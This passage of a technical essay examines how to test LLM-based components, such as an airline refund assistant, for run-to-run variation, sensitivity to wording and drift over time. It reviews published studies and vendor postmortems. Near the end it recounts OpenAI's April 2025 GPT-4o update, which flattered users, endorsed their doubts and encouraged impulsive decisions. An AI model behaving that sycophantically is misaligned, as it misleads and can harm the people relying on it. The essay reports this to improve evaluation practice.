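| 2 | Look up booking, read fare rules, pay $240 on K7Q2 | We've sent $240 back to your card |
| 3 | Read fare rules, look up booking, pay $240 on K7Q2 | Your refund of $240 is on its way |
| 4 | Look up booking, read fare rules, pay $240 on K7O2 | Your refund of $240 is on its way |
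| 5 | Look up booking, read fare rules | You are not due a refund of $240 |

Comparing exact text is easy but misleading here. Runs 1 and 2 count as different, although the customer would not care about the difference. Run 4 paid a stranger but still counts as identical to run 1.

A less strict measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Nicholson (2026) uses it in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* but warns that harmless paraphrases lower the score. Runs 1 and 2, for example, share two of 13 distinct words and score 0.15. The refusal in run 5 would score 0.78 against "You are now due a refund of $240", which has the opposite meaning. A grader that compares meaning would judge both pairs correctly, but it would still miss the stranger's refund if it read only the replies.

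The decision is often the most useful thing to compare. It was to pay in runs 1 to 4 and to refuse in run 5, which is failure B. Even this comparison doesn't separate run 4 from runs 1 to 3 unless the tester defines the decision to include who receives the money.

A tester can also compare the sequence of actions an agent takes in each run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Runs 1 and 3 score only 0.33, because the harmless swap counts as two substitutions in a list of three tools. Runs 1 and 5 score 0.67, although one customer got a refund and the other did not. Runs 1 and 4 score 1, and the tester can find the wrong booking only by checking the arguments, which are the details passed to each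 tool.

Yagubyan ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models, at a temperature of 1. Between runs, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them, while fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly. When a model's tool sequences for a task were very similar across runs, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Argument similarity did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in the arguments benign.

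That may be fair for the tasks in the study, where much of the variation was in search terms, date formats and the phrasing of messages, but it would be a bad rule for refunds. The measure gives equal weight to a reworded email and a wrong booking reference.

Token probabilities from a single run can show that the output might change on another run, as Fu and colleagues suggest. If "pay" had a probability of 55% and "refuse" 45%, another run could easily produce the other word. But a model that reasons before it acts may have made the decision hundreds of tokens earlier. By the time it writes "refuse", the probability of that word may be close to 100%, even if an early choice between almost equally likely tokens led the reasoning to that answer.

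### Would determinism solve the problem?

If the airline's system were deterministic, always producing the same output for the same request, staff could reproduce any complaint, which would be a real gain. Customers with the same claim would also get the same answer, and a test passed today would pass tomorrow, but these two benefits are smaller than they seem.

A model that gives the same output every time can still be wrong every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. The model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one and 0.10 in another. Determinism would not improve Doubao's score, and it would hold Qwen to a single result, which might be the low one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. In 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, the model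 behaved consistently, but the automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 70% of those 52 were genuine errors, by the paper's count.

Outputs also vary because customers rarely send identical requests. Their names, bookings and phrasing differ, and even a deterministic model can give different outputs for two inputs that differ by a word. Nicholson divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature zero, slightly rewording the prompts raised this ratio from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for a small Llama model.

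The evidence is limited, since Nicholson counted differences in wording and not in decisions. The Llama result is also puzzling. The model processed one request at a time with fixed seeds, so if batching explained the variation, each prompt should have produced a single text, but the measured share implies two or three. Still, even a component that always gives the same output for the same input may not treat similar requests alike, as the airline needs it to do.

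Setting the temperature to zero can also make a component worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Another, Devstral 2, did equally well at 0.2 and at zero. Scores were not steadier at zero either. Across all settings, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the spread at zero was sometimes larger than with sampling. Tools and timing, as well as rounding, may have contributed to this variation.

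Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that suppressing variation hides risk. A model defines a range of possible outputs, and a greedy test shows only one of them. An airline that tested with greedy decoding would never see the occasional denials in Hydari and Iqbal's refund example. If it then used sampling in live use, it would learn about them from its customers. If it also used greedy decoding in live use, this exact prompt would be safe, but a slightly different message might make "deny" the most likely choice.

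Joshi and colleagues' main experiment is less convincing. They gave 17 models reworded language tasks and compared their accuracy with that on the originals. Accuracy held up better with sampling than with greedy decoding. For Claude, the ratio of reworded to original accuracy was 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding. But each sampled result was a majority vote of ten answers, while greedy decoding produced only one. Voting can correct errors by itself, as it did for Erratic, so the comparison is weak evidence about a refund desk that samples one answer and acts on it.

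Joshi and colleagues also treat deterministic serving and greedy decoding as nearly the same thing, and much of the dispute comes from this. Batch-invariant kernels remove the rounding differences but still allow sampling. SGLang's sampler accepts a seed, so a tester can run a request with 1,000 seeds, see the range of outcomes, and replay any bad one exactly. This keeps both the variation Joshi and colleagues want to measure and the repeatability He wants. Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is valuable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

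A repeatable set-up makes debugging easier. If the airline edits its prompt and a decision changes, it can tell that the edit was responsible, at least for that request. Auditing a past decision is harder. To replay a refusal from March, the airline would need the full prompt, the fare rules the search returned, every tool result, the settings and seed, and the same model on the same hardware and software. A company that rents its model usually controls only some of these. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging each step of a run, including the tool calls and their results. Even when the airline cannot reproduce the refusal, such a log can show which fare rule the assistant was given.

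## Sensitivity to wording, format and surroundings

Robustness is how stable a component's performance is when its input or surroundings change in ways that should not matter, and someone has to decide which changes those are. For example, two customers with the same claim rarely type the same message, and the booking system may be slow for one of them.

For the refund assistant, the fare rules usually determine whether a change in wording should change the answer. "Please cancel my flight and refund me" and "want my money back, cancel the flight" are the same request. If the customer writes "change" instead of "cancel", different rules apply and the answer should be different. In other cases it depends on the airline. A customer's remark that the trip was for a funeral may be decisive if the airline has bereavement fares, but is irrelevant otherwise. The airline should decide which changes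 matter before it sees the assistant's answers, because afterwards it is easy to excuse a bad answer by calling the change meaningful.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change to a prompt as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. This definition works well for a test with an answer key. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser one. It counts five kinds of rewrite as semantically equivalent, although one adds hedges such as "roughly" and another adds unrelated background such as historical trivia. A model should ignore the trivia but not the hedge, since a request to refund "roughly $240" leaves the amount open.

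### When the answer should change

A component that ignored wording would pass every paraphrase test. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this fault in six models, using 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They changed a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min", applying up to ten such edits in a row. Then they ran each model's program against the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed had solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

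Ismailov and Asanova count a program as adapting to the edit if it fails the original tests, and only 54% did. That figure overstates adaptation, because a program that was simply wrong also counts as adapted, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. However, the prompts in this version of the test kept the original function name, which often describes the original task, so the models had conflicting instructions. With a neutral name, the share of programs that passed the original tests fell from 46% to 34%.

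When Ismailov and Asanova deleted much of the problem text but kept the function name, the programs still passed about 85% of the time, apparently because the models recognised a familiar problem from its name and reproduced the usual solution. An airline should therefore test small edits that ought to change the outcome, such as replacing "refund both tickets" with "refund one ticket", as well as rewordings that ought not to.

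### Running a perturbation test

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a component's input or surroundings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful test of harmless rewordings.

1. **Generate variants.** They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. A program discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
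2. **Check the meaning.** GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text implies another, also had to find that each version implied the other. People then compared about 1,250 pairs, and agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the benchmark.
3. **Run the component.** Each of 13 models answered every wording under the same settings, with greedy decoding.
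4. **Grade the answers.** The same grading rules applied to all wordings of a question.
5. **Compare the results,** both in total and question by question.

The second step removed 23 of 285 reworded prompts in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which had two models from different developers judge each prompt independently and dropped any that either model rejected. A weak check lets errors through. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to replace medical terms with synonyms. The software correctly changed "fever" to "pyrexia", but it also changed "auscultation" to "stethoscope", which replaces an examination with the instrument used for it. A model that changes its answer after a faulty substitution may be right to do so.

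Many tests don't run the original wording a second time. Without that second run, a tester cannot tell an effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Erratic, which fails at random on 10% of attempts, would get different results on any two runs for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of requests. If the airline reworded every request and 18% of the results changed, the rewording would have had no effect.

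### How an average can hide changed answers

Testers commonly report three numbers.

- **The accuracy ratio** is accuracy on the changed inputs divided by accuracy on the originals. Rabanser and colleagues use this ratio for all their robustness scores and cap it at 1.
- **The spread** is the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst wording. Some studies report the standard deviation across wordings instead.
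- **The flip rate** is the share of items whose verdict changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Suppose the airline tests 100 claims in their original wording and in one rewording.

| | Reworded claim handled correctly | Reworded claim handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Original handled correctly** | 70 | 10 |
| **Original handled wrongly** | 10 | 10 |

Twenty of the 100 verdicts flipped, but accuracy is 80% both times, so the ratio is 1 and the spread is zero. Ten customers would have lost a correct decision because of how they phrased the claim, and average accuracy would not show this.

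Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mathematics problems from MATH-500, comparing its result on each original question with its majority result across all wordings of that question. Accuracy was 79.2% by either count, but the two results differed on 9.72% of the questions. These percentages are consistent with a set of 144 questions, of which seven went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right.

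The flip rate depends on how many wordings the tester tries. On the same test, 11.8% of questions had at least one wording with a different verdict from the others, and trying more wordings could raise that share but not lower it. The spread between the best and worst wording also tends to grow as more wordings are tried. Neither the flip rate nor the spread means much unless the tester reports the number of wordings.

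Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording and the share it answers correctly in at least one. These correspond to pass^k and pass@k, with different wordings in place of repeated runs. For some models, the share answered correctly in at least one wording was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original questions, so these models could produce the additional correct answers, but not dependably.

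### Flaw or artefact?

Early studies found that changes in wording and format had very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews two of the best known. Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

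Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid grading. A common automatic method for multiple-choice tests takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without looking at the model's reply. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a reply that doesn't start with an option letter. One of their prompts asks for "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows it would begin with "I". On open questions, a grader that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the answer key has "50 years".

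One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. A template is the text around a question, including the instructions and option labels. The researchers then used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each reply matched the correct answer.

Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, was tested on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the probability method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Under the model grader, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, and rankings were also much more stable. A fixed rule could work well too, since scores from a mathematics grader that recognised equivalent expressions varied about as little as the model grader's.

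This is strong evidence that rigid grading exaggerated the swings in average accuracy. But Hua and colleagues' own human-graded data don't support their further conclusion that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Three students graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, with a majority vote where they disagreed.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
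|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

The model answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA-Diamond, it did so for almost half of the questions. People graded the answers, so rigid grading cannot be the cause. Hua and colleagues cite the same percentages as evidence of stability.

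Both findings can be true on ARC-Challenge because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel in the total score. Gemma-2 had mixed verdicts on 14% of the questions that the students graded, but its average accuracy barely changed. If chance alone decided 140 out of 1,000 questions under each template, the standard deviation of the total score would be only about 0.6 points, close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured.

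The 73% figure can mislead in the other direction, because one differing verdict among 12 counts as a mismatch. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete, as 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA-Diamond. With two possible verdicts, these values mean two randomly chosen templates disagreed on fewer than 10% of questions overall and fewer than 17% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of those disagreements may be grading errors, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with one another least. One customer's risk from an unlucky phrasing is therefore well below 27%, but still too high for an airline to ignore.

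### Later evidence on wording

Hua and colleagues mostly changed the instructions around a question. A developer controls those instructions and can keep them fixed, but customers supply the question itself, which Faghih and colleagues reworded. The table gives some of their results on mathematics. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original verdict differs from majority | At least two different verdicts |
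|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.2% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

I would not put all of the GSM8K losses down to the models.

The stronger models all lost four to six points on average, while their majority answers hardly changed. A few faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern, but Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter check by several judges, and their conclusions held. The newest models they tested, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from April 2025.

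Romanou and colleagues tested two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, they took the variant that lowered scores the most and averaged the drop over the benchmarks. Typing errors, split words and similar errors lowered Claude's score by 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. A customer's typo, such as "refnud", may therefore cause more mistakes than unusual phrasing. But a model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by tidying the language. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be smaller in its normal mode.

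They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If q is the share of wordings in which a model answers a given question correctly, the total variance splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second when the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The second part made up as much as half of the total for some models. It can be large even when wording makes no difference, as with the invented assistant Erratic, whose variance is almost entirely of this kind. Steady, the other invented assistant, has none because it always fails on the same requests. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

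In medicine, Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised models on exam questions. The rate of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. This is weak evidence of clinical risk because the models are old, the sample was 100 questions, some of the "synonyms" were wrong, and the conclusion presents the rate of valid responses as accuracy.

*PSF-Med* (2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. Rewordings that changed how a question framed the presence or absence of a finding flipped 25% to 35% of answers, while simple word substitutions flipped the fewest. On the 500 questions where models had flipped most often, the flip rate was 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so these two rates overstate the problem for ordinary questions.

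Not every test finds an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* ran its 262 checked prompts four times each on four models and detected no reliable shift in the average choice. Individual choices could still have flipped without shifting the average.

It is also unclear whether larger models or longer reasoning help. Faghih and colleagues found that both made the Qwen 3 models more consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which studies models that score recorded behaviour against an instruction, found that larger models were often more sensitive to wording. In its tests, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust. A company cannot assume that a bigger model will solve the problem, so it has to test on its own requests.

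A company cannot simply search for the best prompt template. In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the interaction between the template and the specific example accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. A template that helped with one example hurt with another, and a single template was rarely the best or worst across all examples. Sadrieh nearly halved this variability with a new training method, but a company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it that way.

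Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training, in which the model rewords the question several times before answering. It raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. That would be a bad result for a refund assistant that can pass doubtful cases to staff.

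### Broken tools and changed data formats

An agent's surroundings include its tools, which can fail or change while the customer's request stays the same. In fault injection, a tester makes tools fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. About 90% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected were time-outs, server errors, refusals because of too many requests, or lost connections. The rest were incomplete, garbled or empty replies.

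The format tests changed how data looked but were meant to preserve its meaning. In the airline tasks, the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber", a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", and the tool wrapped its reply in an extra layer of labels. Some parameter names also changed, so the agent had to call the tools differently.

Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, but their scores on reworded instructions varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but have trouble with changes in phrasing. Rewording did more damage on GAIA's open-ended research tasks than on τ-bench's airline tasks. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks allow only a narrow set of valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

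The comparison is less surprising given that few faults reached the agent, whereas the rewordings affected every task. In the preprint's pseudocode, the software makes up to three attempts to recover from each fault, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before the agent receives an error. With faults on 20% of calls, the agent therefore receives an error on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of them. In a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one error is about 19%, compared with 89% without the automatic recovery. The preprint also describes no check that the rewordings kept the original meaning, beyond the instructions to the model that wrote them and a filter for very short texts.

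The fault test also leaves out an important case for refunds, where the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The pseudocode returns an error only when the tool has not run. If an assistant tries again after a lost confirmation, it pays the customer twice. The airline could test for this by letting the payment tool run in a test system, discarding its reply, and checking how much money left the account.

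Changing the format of data may also change its meaning. One change on Rabanser and colleagues' list rewrites dates in the American style, so that 2026-05-06 becomes 05/06/2026, which an American reads as 6 May and a British reader as 5 June. If the assistant refuses a refund because it read the wrong month, the airline has to decide whether to count that as the assistant's failure or a fault in the data.

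## Drift over time in a deployed component

A test result describes a component on the day of the test. Drift over time is a lasting change in a deployed component's behaviour or results. It can happen even if the company running the component has not changed it.

Some researchers use "drift" to mean something other than change over time. Nicholson defines "baseline behavioural drift" as the variability among outputs when someone sends the same prompt many times. By that definition, the invented assistant Erratic drifts constantly, even though it doesn't change and will succeed 90% of the time next year, as it does today.

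Run-to-run variation and drift also need different treatment. Averaging over more runs removes most of the first but not the second, because more runs on one day only measure that day's version more precisely. The remedy for drift is to find out what changed. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, treats sampling, wording, choice of model, and version and time as separate sources of variance, and warns that variance from version and time looks like noise but is systematic. (Żatuchin's data cover only the brands that chatbots recommend, and a correction withdrew several of the original results, but the warning doesn't depend on them.) If "drift" also meant run-to-run variation, any two differing answers would count as evidence that a provider had changed its model.

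### Five things that can change

Even in the narrower sense, people use "drift" for several different events.

| What changed | Example at the airline | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The requests | Summer brings more group bookings | Rerun the spring requests: the results stay the same |
| The model or the system that serves it | The provider moves the model to other hardware | Rerun old requests with the same prompt and documents: the results differ |
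| The airline's own set-up | Someone edits the prompt, replaces a document or fine-tunes the model | Restore the old version: the old results return |
| The world | The fare rules change | Check old answers against the new rules: some are now wrong |
| The grader | A provider updates the model that acts as judge | Regrade stored replies: the verdicts differ |

A change in the mix of requests can greatly affect the failure rate. If the share of group bookings rises from 10% to 20% in summer, the failure rate of Steady, which fails only on group bookings, doubles. A fixed test set won't reveal this, because its mix of requests stays the same.

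Scores can fall even when the assistant hasn't become worse, because the world or the grader has changed. If an answer key predates a rule change, replies that correctly apply the new rule count as wrong. If an airline uses another company's model as the judge, scores can also fall because that model has become stricter. The airline can check for this by keeping a few hundred old replies that its own staff have graded, and having the judge grade them again whenever a score moves.

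Many providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, often called a snapshot. Using a snapshot protects against announced updates, but Żatuchin points out that the provider can still change batching, numerical precision, safety layers or routing without changing the version name.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence of drift is easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number such as 17077 is prime, after thinking step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

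Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original test used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures given in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that on such a test a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that neither version could really tell primes from composites.

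Chen and colleagues' revised test has 500 primes and 500 composites, which makes it possible to check the objection.

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since that version answered "composite" almost every time. A program that looked only at the last digit would match GPT-4's March score of about 84% on this test, even though the March row looks more like real ability. The program would call every number ending in an even digit or a 5 composite, which catches about 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and call everything else prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out numbers with factors below 30.

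Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Another reply, however, included the false statement that 4323 is not divisible by 3 (it is 3 × 1441). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability.

The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. On 50 programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June replies passed, so the programs had improved, but an application that ran the replies directly would still have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that knowing the capability is still there is little comfort to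 a developer whose product has stopped working.

On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, a check that many later studies omit, and found that 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Ordinary variation between runs therefore explains only a small part of the 27%.

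### Daily scores and the missing repeat

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch changes in newer models as they happen. It has just over 100 short tests, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a cipher or planning a route on a transit map. A full run costs less than $50. The reported results cover 16 models from 17 to 31 August 2026, with each test run at most once a day.

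Scores and rankings changed from day to day. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August. No model's scores rose or fell steadily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

The data cannot show that the models changed, because ordinary variation would also reshuffle the rankings. The two GPT models averaged 73% and 72%. Suppose that for each model, only 20 of 100 tests were uncertain, with an even chance of passing. Each model's daily score would then have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the gap between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The weaker model would score higher on more than a third of days, even if neither model changed.

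To separate drift from noise, a tester has to run the tests at least twice on the same day. If scores differ more between days than within a day, something probably changed. GardenBench has no same-day repeats, so it lacks the second figure. (A lasting drop of ten points would have stood out anyway, and nothing like that happened in those two weeks.)

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues also point to a trial run in which GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and scored lower the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The change may have lowered the score, but a record score is usually followed by a lower one by chance alone.

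### Three faults in the systems that run Claude

Three faults made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, although Anthropic had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

The routing error began on 5 August, when some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

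The share of users who noticed could be much larger than the share of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a rate of 0.8% per message, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one misrouting, if misroutings are independent. But the errors clustered, because once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Some users therefore got a long run of poor replies while others got none.

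A second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

A workaround had hidden the remaining fault since the previous winter. Anthropic added the workaround after finding in December 2024 that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, believing they no longer needed it.

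The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. At certain batch sizes, the routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It then switched to an exact routine, which was slightly less efficient.

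Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked replies by hand, and tried changes on a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score may not drop. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause.

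The routing error was especially hard to find because it affected so few requests. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower average accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, and only if every affected request would otherwise have succeeded. A test that bypasses the production routing will miss such an error regardless of its size. Anthropic's remedies include running quality evaluations continuously on the live systems.

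It also added a check for unexpected characters in the output, which is much more sensitive to that kind of fault than an accuracy score. Thai script hardly ever belongs in a reply to an English question, so even a few cases in a thousand would be a clear warning.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The following spring, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected, so the cause this time was the software around the model, which an airline would write itself.

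On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Many users disliked the change, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

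On 26 March, it introduced a way to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete older reasoning once. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. (Loss of information within a session is a different kind of drift, but here a software release caused it.)

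Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last change, made on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

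With enough evaluations, at least one is likely to show a drop by chance. This drop appeared in two models, which makes a real effect more likely, but a drop of this size is easy to miss. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation between identical runs of the coding agents they tested.

Users had argued over the evidence before Anthropic published its explanation. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analyzed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had reasoned less deeply since the start of the year. All three changes came later, so they cannot account for everything Laurenzo reported. Other users pointed to a fall in a benchmark score. The researcher Paul Calcraft replied that the earlier and later scores came from different sets of tasks, and that results on the shared tasks differed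 only slightly.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

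The new version did well in the usual tests and in an A/B test, where the small group of users who received it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. An airline that judged updates by customer ratings would have the same problem, because a customer refunded by mistake is likely to give a better rating than one whose claim the assistant correctly refused.

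### How many test cases a comparison needs

The standard defence against drift is a regression test. The tester runs a fixed set of requests before every release, and also on a schedule in case the provider changes something without notice. The answer key, grader and settings have to stay the same for scores to be comparable between runs.

Suppose the airline's current version handles 90% of requests correctly and a new one handles 87%. That would mean 3,000 more failures a month. The airline wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of requests it needs per version is about:

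n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

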